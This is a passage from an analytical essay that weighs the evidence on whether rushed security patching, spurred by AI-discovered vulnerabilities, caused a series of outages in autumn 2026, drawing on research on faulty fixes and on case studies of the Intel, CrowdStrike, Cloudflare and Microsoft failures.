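Practitioners describe skipped tests as common, but the ones quoted in the press give no numbers. Yuval Itzchakov told Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, "often without the full testing cycle". "Often" could mean one emergency patch in five or four in five. Itzchakov co-founded A Security, which sells automated attack testing and benefits from concern about unpatched flaws. Jeff Collins, who told Forlini that testing still runs "at human speed", heads WanAware, which sells an IT platform. Their interests don't make them wrong, and Steinhauer, who has no product to sell, says much the same.

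John Cosgrove, who runs the consultancy Walden Advisory, told Reuters that banks and other companies had used AI mainly to cut costs, leaving them with technical weaknesses that the faster pace of change has exposed. If he is right, a team may have too few testers because its employer cut costs earlier, as well as because there are so many new patches.

The research doesn't supply the missing number either. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed only studies of software development, so their review covers people who write and test software but not operators who install patches. Dissanayake and colleagues studied an operator, but they measured delays, not omitted tests. About 15% of the late tasks were in the testing phase. They did come across one omitted check, when the contractor failed to verify an installation properly and the agency learned from its customers that their printers had stopped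 working.

An operator could use its change records to measure how much testing staff skip, by comparing the tests its policy required for each patch with the tests staff ran. It would need separate figures for emergency and routine patches, because if a team skips a fifth of its tests in both cases, short deadlines aren't the cause.

Before deadlines became so short, operators often accepted the risk of leaving a patch uninstalled rather than install it untested. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a survey by Crameri and colleagues of 50 system administrators, 70% of whom avoided installing patches because testing, installation and the reporting of later problems were poorly connected. A binding three-day deadline largely removes that option. Unless the team can take the machine offline or gain time with a mitigation, it has to shorten some part of the work, and testing is one of the few steps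 it can shorten without anyone else's agreement.

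## How often do security fixes break things, and how?

The risk of shortening tests depends on how often patches are faulty. If almost none were faulty, testing each one would mainly give attackers more time. Two large studies of source code found that faulty fixes are common. But many faults never affect a particular operator, so the hospital's risk from each patch is much lower than the rates in those studies.

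### What researchers counted

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), studied fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a summary on a software developer's blog, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

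Fixes for concurrency bugs, which appear when several tasks run at once and interfere with each other, were wrong most often, at 39%. A common remedy is to make one task wait for another, but that can leave two tasks waiting for each other forever. Such faults also depend on timing, so a test can pass many times before it fails.

Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files they were changing. To tell whether these newcomers are more likely to write bad fixes, we would also need to know how many of the correct fixes came from them. The blog summary lists tight timelines among the main causes of bad fixes, because developers have no time to think about side effects and testers can't run thorough regression tests. It gives no figure for how many bad fixes were rushed.

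These were bugs of all kinds, but Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, looked only at security fixes. From the US database of CVEs as of December 2016, they collected 4,080 code changes that fixed 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Somebody has to correct a faulty fix, and the correction usually shows up in the project's history, so they searched each history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE number or the original fix.

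Li and Paxson found more than one change for 22% of the vulnerabilities. If developers had made all the changes within 24 hours, they assumed the changes were parts of one fix. That left 440 vulnerabilities, 14.2% of the total, and they examined a random 50 by hand. In 26 cases the original fix was incomplete, so the vulnerability was still partly open. In 17 it was regressive, meaning it introduced a new error that somebody later had to correct. Four of these cases had both faults, and the other 11 of the 50 needed only harmless additions such as documentation.

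An estimated 7% of security fixes in the whole collection were incomplete and 5% were regressive, based on scaling up the sample. Some had both faults, so roughly 11% had at least one. The 5% estimate is based on only 17 cases, and from sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%.

Li and Paxson think their method misses some faults, because developers don't always mention the original fix when they correct it. The 24-hour rule may hide others, because the study would have counted a fix as harmless if it broke a program so badly that developers repaired it the same afternoon. On the other hand, the study covers changes to source code, which users may not receive for weeks. For more than half of the vulnerabilities, the fix was in the code over a week before public disclosure, so developers had time to correct some regressions before any operator installed them.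 But the median time to correct a regressive fix was 33 days, and an incomplete one took about six months.

Security fixes might be safer than other bug fixes because they are smaller. The median security fix changed seven lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and earlier research had linked larger changes to more corrections afterwards. But Li and Paxson's method probably undercounted faults, so they left open whether security fixes are more or less risky. A small change can also do a lot of damage. The libfold fix that stopped the blood results might have been a single line.

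Both studies predate patches written by AI systems, which may fail at a different rate. More recent work covers other aspects of the problem. Ruohonen (2025), in *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers*, analysed how long Linux developers take to fix regressions. *Characterizing Regression Bug Inducing Changes*, presented in April 2026, divides the causes of regressions into two types. Intrinsic errors are mistakes in the new code, such as faulty logic or using a value without checking that it exists. Compatibility errors occur when a change is correct in itself but conflicts with assumptions elsewhere in the system. The libfold fix caused a compatibility error.

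### What happens when the number of fixes rises

Most regressions affect only some users. Li and Paxson estimated that 5% of fixes contain a regression. If one regression in 50 affected a given firm, one fix in 1,000 would break something there. The one in 50 is a made-up figure for illustration, and the real one would vary a great deal between firms.

If the firm installs 60 fixes a month, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999^60, or about 94%, so the chance of at least one breakage is about 6%. With 1,200 fixes a month, that chance is about 70%. On average, the firm would go from one breakage every 17 months to more than one a month. In general, the chance of at least one breakage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the risk from each fix and n is the number of fixes. The example uses 60 and 1,200 because Microsoft fixed roughly that many vulnerabilities in November 2025 and November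 2026.

The firm in this example tests each fix as carefully as before, so a rise in breakages is not enough to show that teams are cutting tests. This matters for explaining the outages of October and November 2026. If the firm also rushed its testing and the risk doubled to one fix in 500, the chance of at least one breakage in a month with 1,200 fixes would rise from 70% to 91%. The average number of breakages would double from 1.2 to 2.4, a much smaller increase than the twentyfold rise already caused by the extra fixes.

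The calculation assumes that every fix applies to the firm, but few firms use everything Microsoft makes. If only a fifth of the 1,200 fixes are for software the firm runs, it installs 240, and the chance of a breakage falls to about 21%.

It also assumes that each fix succeeds or fails independently, but fixes from the same developers, tested on the same machines, may share a fault. Suppose the 1,200 fixes came in groups of ten that always fail together. The chance of any breakage in a month would be only about 11%, but ten fixes would then fail at once. The average would still be 1.2 faulty fixes a month, but they would be concentrated in fewer, worse months.

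Finally, the calculation leaves out bundling. Microsoft combines many Windows fixes into one monthly update, so a firm does not install 1,200 separate patches. Bundling leaves the 70% unchanged if the risk comes from the code of each fix, but it makes a rollback more harmful, because removing one bad fix also removes the good ones in the same update. If the risk comes from installation, such as a restart that fails, the number of packages matters more. With 12 packages a month and one installation in 1,000 going wrong, the risk of at least one failure that month is only about 1%.

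Failures at Intel, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare help explain how faults get past a maker's checks. They are unusually large and well documented, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary patches fail. Only Intel's was a patch in the strict sense. CrowdStrike was updating the rules its software uses to detect attacks, and Cloudflare was deploying a mitigation.

### Intel's processor updates, January 2018

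Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in processor design. A processor saves time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. In the second variant of Spectre, an attacker manipulates those predictions so that the processor leaves traces of secret data. Intel's fix included new microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) that let operating systems restrict the predictions. Many customers received it through firmware updates from their computer's manufacturer.

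Intel had much longer to prepare than today's deadlines allow. In a letter to a US congressional committee, Intel (2018) wrote that Google's security researchers had told it about the flaws in June 2017. The researchers published them on 3 January 2018. TechRadar's *US lawmakers grill Intel and company over the handling of Meltdown* reports that the companies involved had planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January, but the news leaked early. Intel still had more than six months to prepare, about a week less than planned.

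On 11 January, Intel reported that some computers with its Broadwell and Haswell processors were restarting more often after the update. According to IT-Online (2018), about a week later Intel had found similar behaviour on four more processor families, including newer ones, and had reproduced it internally. On 22 January, Intel asked computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the update. Fortune (2018) noted that the faulty patches had come "after months of development".

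TechPowerUp's *Intel Announces Root Cause of Meltdown, Spectre Patch Reboot Issue Identified* (2018) reproduces Intel's statement of 22 January, in which Intel announced that it had found the cause of the reboots on Broadwell and Haswell. Intel did not describe the cause or explain which test had missed it. A regression test run for long enough on enough machines could probably have caught the fault, since Intel's engineers reproduced it soon after customers complained. It is unknown whether Intel omitted such a test or ran one that was too short.

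A staged rollout would have been less reliable at catching the restarts, which Intel now describes as "rare incidences". Suppose one updated machine in 1,000 restarted unexpectedly on any given day. A canary group of 50 machines would have only a 5% chance of seeing a restart on the first day, and it would take two weeks for the chance to reach 50%. Even then, staff might dismiss a single restart as bad luck. A cloud company with 20,000 updated machines would see about 20 restarts a day and could compare that rate with the rate on machines without the update. For a rare fault, the number of machines and how long they run the update before wider release matter more than whether there is a canary group.

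The fault could also cause data loss or corruption, according to Microsoft. Its *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* switched off the Windows protection that relied on the new microcode, which prevented the problem in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft also gave administrators a setting to turn the protection on and off by hand. Customers who turned it off became vulnerable to Variant 2 again, but as of 25 January Microsoft knew of no attacks that used the flaw. Ubuntu's maintainers went further and returned to the microcode of July 2017, according to a package log that a reader posted under TechPowerUp's article.

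Intel had more people test the update before reissuing it. It sent early versions to industry partners, released the update for some Skylake processors first, and kept distributing test versions for other families so that partners could carry out "extensive testing" (Intel statement on DV Hardware). On 20 February, Shenoy (2018), in *Latest Intel Security news*, announced updates for several more families after customers and partners had tested them. Wider testing is easier once a flaw is public. Linux kernel developers object to secrecy because a small closed group has limited means of testing, and their objection may also apply to Intel's original update.

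### CrowdStrike's detection update, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs in the Windows kernel and starts early in the boot process, so a fault in the sensor can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content, the data that defines which behaviour the sensor should look for, reached customers faster. A program called the Content Validator checked it, and CrowdStrike then sent it out without a staged rollout. Customers who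 kept an older version still received the new content, which crashed any Windows sensor from version 7.11 onwards.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault, which had been present since February, to a new type of detection rule. The rule type had 21 fields for comparing activity on the computer with known attack patterns, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of this type had a wildcard in field 21, which would match any value, so the sensor never needed the missing one.

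For the same reason, CrowdStrike's tests didn't reveal the mismatch. Developers had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, and every rule in them had a wildcard in field 21. A stress test on 5 March also passed. CrowdStrike released its first rule of this type the same day and three more in April, all without trouble.

One of two new rules released on 19 July contained a specific pattern in field 21. The Content Validator approved the rule because the validator also expected 21 values. When the sensor next checked a message between programs, it looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but this did not repair machines that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99% of sensors were back online.

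CrowdStrike released the rules as part of "regular operations", to collect data on possible new attack methods, and not in response to an emergency. It says it trusted them because of the test in March, the validator, and the success of the earlier releases. These reasons closely resemble the justifications Hollnagel lists, that somebody has already checked the work and that it is normally all right. The validator was a weak safeguard against this fault because it relied on the same wrong definition as the rules it checked.

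Loading the new file onto a single test machine would very probably have exposed the problem, because an ordinary message between Windows programs was enough to trigger the crash. A test with a specific pattern in each field would very probably have exposed it too. A canary group would have worked just as well, since the fault was common and appeared quickly. Even the few minutes that Souppaya and Scarfone allow for canaries in an emergency would probably have been enough.

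CrowdStrike's build tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and its sensor checks that a value exists before reading it. Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field of every rule type, and the company tests each new rule individually. It releases new content to a canary group first and then to progressively larger groups, waiting between releases to watch for problems. Customers can also decide when and where to install it. Any one of these measures would probably have prevented the worldwide crash, though CrowdStrike chose them knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

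### Cloudflare's response to the React flaw, December 2025

Cloudflare passes web traffic between visitors and its customers' sites and filters out attacks. In early December 2025, the makers of React, a popular set of tools for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. TechInformed reports that the React team gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Cloudflare's customers needed time to patch their sites, so Cloudflare adjusted its filter to block attacks in the meantime.

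Cloudflare (2025) explains that its filter stored only the first 128 kilobytes of each request for inspection. Engineers began gradually raising the limit to one megabyte to match the default in a widely used React framework. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new filter rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

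They did this through a different system, which sent settings to every server within seconds and couldn't roll them out gradually. They used a killswitch, a command for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Cloudflare had used it many times, and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but it had never been used on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older version of Cloudflare's software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to record the result of the rules it hadn't run. Because that result didn't exist, the software returned an error instead of the web page.

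The command went out at 08:47, and within a minute it had reached the whole network. Staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts, and had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. In those 25 minutes, the fault affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The bug had been in the code for years. The newer version of the software, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake, did not fail.

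The React flaw was urgent, but Cloudflare's account gives no reason why the testing tool had to be disabled on every server within seconds. Engineers gradually rolled out the change that seemed risky, but they disabled the tool everywhere at once because that change seemed trivial. A regression test that used the killswitch on this type of rule in the older software would have caught the bug, as would a staged rollout. If the command had first gone to 1% of servers, followed by a five-minute pause, the errors might have affected only about 0.3% of traffic, provided that the alerts were sensitive enough to detect them.

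Cloudflare already knew about this weakness. On 18 November, a routine update to its bot-detection system had spread across the network just as quickly and caused an outage of more than two hours. The company had begun to change how it distributed settings but had not finished by 5 December. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare promised to treat settings like software, with a gradual rollout, measures of success defined in advance, and an automatic rollback if they aren't met.

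Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company completed this work in April. Most internal settings changes now roll out gradually. A service that receives settings it can't read keeps using the old ones where possible. Engineers must follow a set of coding rules, and AI reviewers check all code against them. Cloudflare believes these rules would have prevented both outages by stopping the faulty code before it went into use. That is plausible, but the company wrote the rules after it knew which bugs to look for.

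The improvements themselves carried risks. Another outage, on 20 February, began when engineers tried to automate a manual task involving customers' internet addresses as part of the programme to prevent outages (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Where the faults got through

| | Intel | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Processor microcode | Detection rules | A test tool, switched off during a mitigation |
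| Urgency | High after an early leak, but months to prepare | Routine | High for the mitigation, not for the tool |
| Missing or bypassed check | Not disclosed in the January statement | Test of field 21, staged rollout | Test of the killswitch on this rule type, staged rollout |
| Would a regression test have caught it? | Probably, with enough machines and time | Yes | Yes |
| Would a staged rollout have caught it? | Only a large, slow one | Yes, within minutes | Yes, within minutes |
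| What the maker did afterwards | Had partners test the new version | Tested every rule, added staged rollout | Added staged rollout and automatic rollback for settings |

None of the three companies reports that an engineer skipped a required test to meet a deadline. They would have reason to leave that out, since customers and courts may judge a careless employee more harshly than an unlucky combination of bugs. But the detailed accounts from CrowdStrike and Cloudflare describe staff who followed the normal process. Both companies released software slowly after many checks, but released settings and detection rules quickly with few checks. Managers had accepted the risk of the faster process long before the failures.

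CrowdStrike and Cloudflare built their fast release routes to respond quickly to attackers, then used them for work that wasn't urgent. CrowdStrike was collecting data, and Cloudflare was turning off a tool it didn't need. These cases complicate the idea that time pressure makes people cut corners. Comparing required tests with completed ones would have shown little wrong at either company, because their processes required too few tests.

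The fast routes also saved less time than they seemed to. Adding a canary group and a pause of several minutes would have delayed CrowdStrike's data collection, but the delay would hardly have mattered. Cloudflare wrote of its own system in December 2025 that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary".

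## Were the outages of autumn 2026 caused by rushed patching?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, flights stopped across the US, several banks had trouble with payments, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. Within days, politicians, bankers and security executives were blaming a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. They were claiming both that security patches broke these systems and that staff had tested the patches too little because they were in a hurry. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim in a few cases, but almost none for the second.

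### PHP2Shell, the emergency in October

Events in October had made the explanation easy to believe. On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) reported that both flaws let an attacker run code on a web server remotely, and that they set off mass patching worldwide. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) credits the discovery to security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models.

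Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would exploit them before they were fixed. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This mitigation gives staff time to test a patch, but visitors are certain to lose some service, whereas an untested patch might have done no harm.

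The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the work to patch PHP led to limited outages and service delays. It gives no count of these problems, so it is impossible to estimate how often the patch caused trouble.

Early on, attackers seem to have done little damage. By 26 October, they had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). By early December, Irei was asking whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

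The low number of attacks doesn't settle that dispute, because the danger may have been small or operators may have patched and closed their sites quickly enough to avoid it. The decoys suggest that the danger was real, since attackers were looking for vulnerable servers and could break into them. Better evidence would come from operators who patched late. If attackers broke into a large share of the servers still unpatched after, say, two weeks, the alarm was justified.

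Operators had to decide without that evidence, but they knew on 21 October that the flaws were critical and public, and that web servers are exposed to the internet. CISA's new rules could require agencies to patch such a flaw within three days. Patching within days was therefore a reasonable choice. The case for closing a site is weaker, because it depends on how much harm the closure does and how long the patch takes to test.

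Another AI-assisted discovery followed in November, when the start-up Calif announced that it had found a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies rely on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a security update, and on 17 November US authorities urged organisations to install it. That was the last day of the outages, so the Java patch is unlikely to have caused the earlier ones. But it gave maintenance teams a second urgent job within four weeks of the first.

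### Six days in November

The table grades the two claims for each outage. "Documented" means the operator has published a technical account. "Asserted" means someone in a position to know has made the claim without publishing evidence. "Inferred" means the claim depends on timing or general facts about patching, and "contradicted" means a more specific account points to another cause.

| Organisation | Its own explanation | Did a security patch cause it? | Was the patch rushed? |
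|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Defect in a July fix, exposed by heavy load | Documented that a fix did, but its purpose is unknown | Contradicted for November, unknown for July |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Replacement of copper wire with fibre | Contradicted | No patch involved |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in a hardware system | Asserted by a senator's office | Asserted by unnamed sources |
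| Bank of America, same week | Security patching in real time | Asserted by its chief executive | Inferred |
| United Airlines, 16 November | System outage | Inferred | Inferred |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Inferred | Inferred |
| Marriott, 17 November | Technical issue | Inferred | Inferred |
| NSA, 17 November | Scheduled routine maintenance | Asserted by the director of national intelligence | Asserted by unnamed sources |

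### Microsoft's fix had worked for three months

A rush in November is easiest to rule out in the best-documented case. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows on the company's network gateway, the servers through which customers reach its email service, Exchange Online. The defect occurred only in a configuration that Exchange Online uses, so standard Windows machines did not have it.

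The bug behind the Microsoft 365 outage arrived in July with an update written for Microsoft's gateway servers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update passed load tests, which check how software copes with heavy traffic, and then ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months. The bug caused lock contention. When several tasks need the same data, a lock lets one task use it while the others wait. A machine with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them can end up waiting for the same lock. On the gateway servers, this eventually used up the processor and memory, and the servers stopped responding.

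Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, but lock contention was worse on the newer, more powerful servers. Testing on weaker machines is normally the cautious choice because software that runs well on them should also run well on stronger ones, though lock contention can be an exception. The laboratories also used a different mix of traffic, according to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*.

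North American traffic then reached its daily peak while Microsoft was short of gateway capacity. The Exchange Online gateway was also carrying traffic from Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Teams, which had moved there about 15 hours earlier. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes this move as automatic and routine, and puts the missing capacity at nearly 14%. With 14% of servers gone, each remaining server must carry about 16% more traffic, even before the Teams traffic is added.

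When the first servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each server would have had five times its normal load. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region also failed.

In its preliminary report of 15 November, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but in its final report it attributed the loss to planned maintenance. That maintenance might have included installing security patches, so the autumn's surge in patches could have contributed indirectly, but this is a guess.

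The fix had been running since July, so nobody rushed it into service in November. Staff could have hurried when they wrote and tested it, but there is no evidence that they did. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Microsoft didn't specify what the fix was for, so it may not have been a security patch. An unhurried team could easily have made the same mistake, since it would probably have tested on the same laboratory machines.

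A load test could have found the defect if Microsoft had run it on the newest servers, with Teams and email traffic together, at the daily peak and with some servers switched off. It is fair to expect such a test, even though the combination sounds elaborate, because Microsoft writes that the three conditions together were within normal operating parameters.

A longer soak time would not have reliably exposed the fault. The fix had already run through more than three months of weekday peaks, far longer than the few weeks that Souppaya and Scarfone suggest for a routine patch. More time helps only if the dangerous combination happens to occur. Engineers could have created that combination deliberately in July by moving Teams traffic onto a small group of updated servers at a busy hour and watching what happened.

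The fix would also have been easier to undo in July. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the company's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the previous code. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, and Office Watch reports that the new update was first installed at 07:20 the next morning. Customers therefore waited 15 hours for the repair to begin, and almost nine more for the disruption to end. Waiting traffic also slowed the recovery by repeatedly overwhelming servers as they restarted.

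### The FAA, United, Apple and Marriott

The FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November, the longest such stop in 25 years. Officials' explanation doesn't involve a security patch. They said a project to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable at an FAA facility in Arkansas had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

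It fits a different explanation that Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, gave reporters. He blamed "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). An old system can fail when it receives more data than its designers expected, whether because of a faster cable, a surge of users or a patch. More testing could help in all three cases, but a longer patch deadline would help only when a patch is the cause.

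United Airlines had a system outage on 16 November that delayed departing flights. The next day, Marriott had trouble with sign-ins on its website and app, which it called a technical issue. In both cases, the link to patching is only an inference from the date.

Apple gave slightly more detail, blaming an internal update for the outages that hit its App Store, Apple Music and other services on 17 November. An update may contain security patches, but companies also make updates to add features, replace equipment or change settings. Apple's statement is evidence that a change caused the outages, but not that the change was meant to fix a vulnerability or that anyone skipped a test.

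### What the banks said, and what others said for them

JPMorgan Chase attributed its trouble on 16 November to "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment on its own sites, according to Slashdot's *JPMorgan Chase Glitch Disrupts Online Banking Across Major US Banks* (2026). The bank also said it was not a cyberattack. The bug could have come from a faulty patch or been there for years.

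The case that rushed patching caused the outages comes mainly from Washington. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patching was linked to "banking outages" and to outages at the NSA. Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his staff may well have had information that the public lacked. The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private talks, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report.

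Those sources described fixes that temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the Sun that organisations were trying to push through many patches at once. This points to volume as much as haste, since more patches cause more breakages even if each one is tested as carefully as before. The bank would need to test each patch more if the problem was haste, or install fewer patches on the same night if it was volume.

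Brian Moynihan is the most direct witness because he runs Bank of America. His explanation of real-time patching, which Betz reported, makes patching a likely cause of at least some of the trouble. But his remark about glitches was general, so it doesn't show which patch failed, how long staff had tested it or whether the same explanation applies to JPMorgan Chase.

The reports may also count one failure several times. Forlini reports that Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. But ABC News describes technical issues at JPMorgan Chase that set off delays at several other large banks. If a customer of one bank could not send money to an account at Chase, both banks might appear to have failed. One fault at Chase that affected all three banks would be much weaker evidence of an industry-wide patching problem than three separate faults.

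In a Reuters report in The Straits Times, banking executives said they were rushing to deal with patches after the outage, and a source at one major bank said there was still a lot of work to do. These accounts confirm that banks were under pressure, but a rush that followed the outage can't have caused it. Another source said the US banking regulator had contacted lenders to assess the impact and ask about communication with customers. The regulator would learn more about the cause by asking which change each bank had made before the failure and how staff had tested it.

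### The NSA's maintenance and Clayton's explanation

The NSA said that an internal network for classified information went offline on 17 November "during scheduled routine maintenance". Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. He said this had happened at the NSA that day.

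Both accounts could be true, because many organisations install patches during scheduled maintenance. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, so he was in a good position to know the cause, but he spoke on the day of the outage, when investigators may have had only a first theory. The next day, he described the whole series of outages more broadly to a House committee as separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes".

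Warner's office and the Washington Sun's sources support Clayton's account, but they may not be independent of it. The NSA would probably brief both the director of national intelligence and the Senate intelligence committee, so all three accounts could come from the same briefing. The evidence that a patch caused the outage is still better for the NSA than for JPMorgan Chase, because a named official connected a specific patch to a specific failure.

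The dates are harder to reconcile with rushed patching. The NSA's network failed 27 days after the PHP patches came out and nearly three weeks after CISA's 29 October deadline for civilian agencies. If staff installed the patch on 17 November during routine maintenance, they had ample time to test it. But they might have installed it quickly in October and restarted some systems only in November, so a fault caused by the rush could have appeared weeks later. The two public statements give no evidence for one possibility over the other.

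Testing a patch on a single canary machine would normally show whether a system restarts afterward. It would miss a failure that occurs only when many systems restart together, for example because each needs another to be running first. A rehearsal on a copy of the network might have found such a failure, but a copy of a classified network is expensive to build and maintain.

### Why patching became the common explanation

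Officials had a reason to prefer this explanation, because the outages had set off fears of a cyberattack and a botched patch is less alarming. Mullin told reporters he was 98% certain that it wasn't an attack, and the government and most of the affected companies said there was no evidence of one. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said companies' patching was sometimes "creating short-term disruption", but also that each outage had a distinct cause. Both statements can be true if patching caused some of the failures and not others.

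Academics, who were not selling patching tools, were divided. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that detecting flaws had become dramatically better, but correcting them had not sped up equally. His colleague Vasant Dhar complained that "no one has fully explained anything". Both can be right, because Sundararajan was describing a general problem and Dhar was asking what caused particular outages.

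Even if patching were proven to have caused the outages, operators might still have made the right decision. Cliff Steinhauer, the National Cybersecurity Alliance director who described skipped tests, compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

### How unusual was the week?

Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, United, Apple, Marriott and the NSA all had outages between 12 and 17 November, which makes seven failures in six days if the banks' trouble counts as one. That seemed to many people like too many to be a coincidence. Whether they were right depends on how many large outages happen in an ordinary week.

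If outages of this size happen independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such events, gives the chance of seven or more in the same week. At an average of one outage a week, that would happen about once in 230 years. At two a week, it would happen about once in four years, and at four a week, about once every nine weeks. The cluster would therefore be very unlikely by chance if the average rate is low and fairly ordinary if it is high, but nobody quoted the rate during the debate.

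Records from single companies suggest that outages aren't very rare. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where developers store and share code, had five in August 2026. *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) links them to rapid growth in GitHub's automation and AI coding services. One lasted almost eight hours and came less than a week after another major incident. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) identifies a new peak in traffic as its immediate cause. GitHub's failures mostly affect software developers, so they aren't equivalent to a nationwide halt to flights, but they show that a large service can fail often without a faulty patch.

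Autumn 2025 is a better comparison because it came before most of the surge in patches. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) reports that an accidental configuration change disrupted Microsoft 365 for almost nine hours on 29 October. Cloudflare's two outages followed on 18 November and 5 December. According to The Stack, a change to how Microsoft distributed traffic caused long delays for British users on 9 December, and Microsoft had another outage six weeks later. The two companies therefore had four substantial failures in the six weeks to 9 December. All four followed a change to a working system, but none of the changes was a security patch in the strict sense.

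News coverage also makes clusters look larger. Trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website is rarely national news, but reporters had a reason to mention Marriott when email, flights and banks had just failed. The worst week of a year also tends to look improbable when it is picked out in hindsight. A year has 52 weeks, so a one-in-200 week will occur in roughly one year out of four.

The severity of the outages is harder to explain this way. The Microsoft failure reached 74 countries and territories within about an hour, and the FAA hadn't stopped flights nationwide for so long in 25 years. But these two outages have the most detailed explanations, and neither explanation involves a security patch rushed out that autumn. The remaining failures were shorter or more limited, and patching probably caused some of them.

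The timing is only weak evidence that rushed patching caused the outages. Microsoft normally publishes its monthly security update on the second Tuesday, which was November 10, two days before the first outage. But about a quarter of all outages would fall in the week after a monthly update even if updates and outages were unrelated. October's update was even larger, with about 1,400 fixes compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stanciuc cites. Many firms would have been installing those fixes well into November, so comparing the two months can't isolate the effect of patching either.

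A better test would use operators' own records over a longer period. For each change, whether a security patch or not, an operator could record how much testing it received and whether an outage followed within a day. A higher failure rate for patches with shortened tests would support the claim about haste. If tested and untested patches failed equally often, but the number of patches had risen sharply, the problem would be volume. Nobody has published this comparison for the operators that failed in November, although Stanciuc reports that senators and a new House bill already point to the speed at which AI finds flaws.

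## Does change-management research favour slower or faster change?

Many software engineers believe that faster changes fail less often, and they can cite more than a decade of surveys. People who blamed the November outages on rushed patching assumed the opposite. The engineers think a team should release many small changes, test each one automatically and have a colleague review it. A small change is easier to check, and if it breaks something, the team knows where to look and has little to undo. In their view, approval by people outside the team only adds delay, and changes that wait for it pile up into larger, riskier releases.

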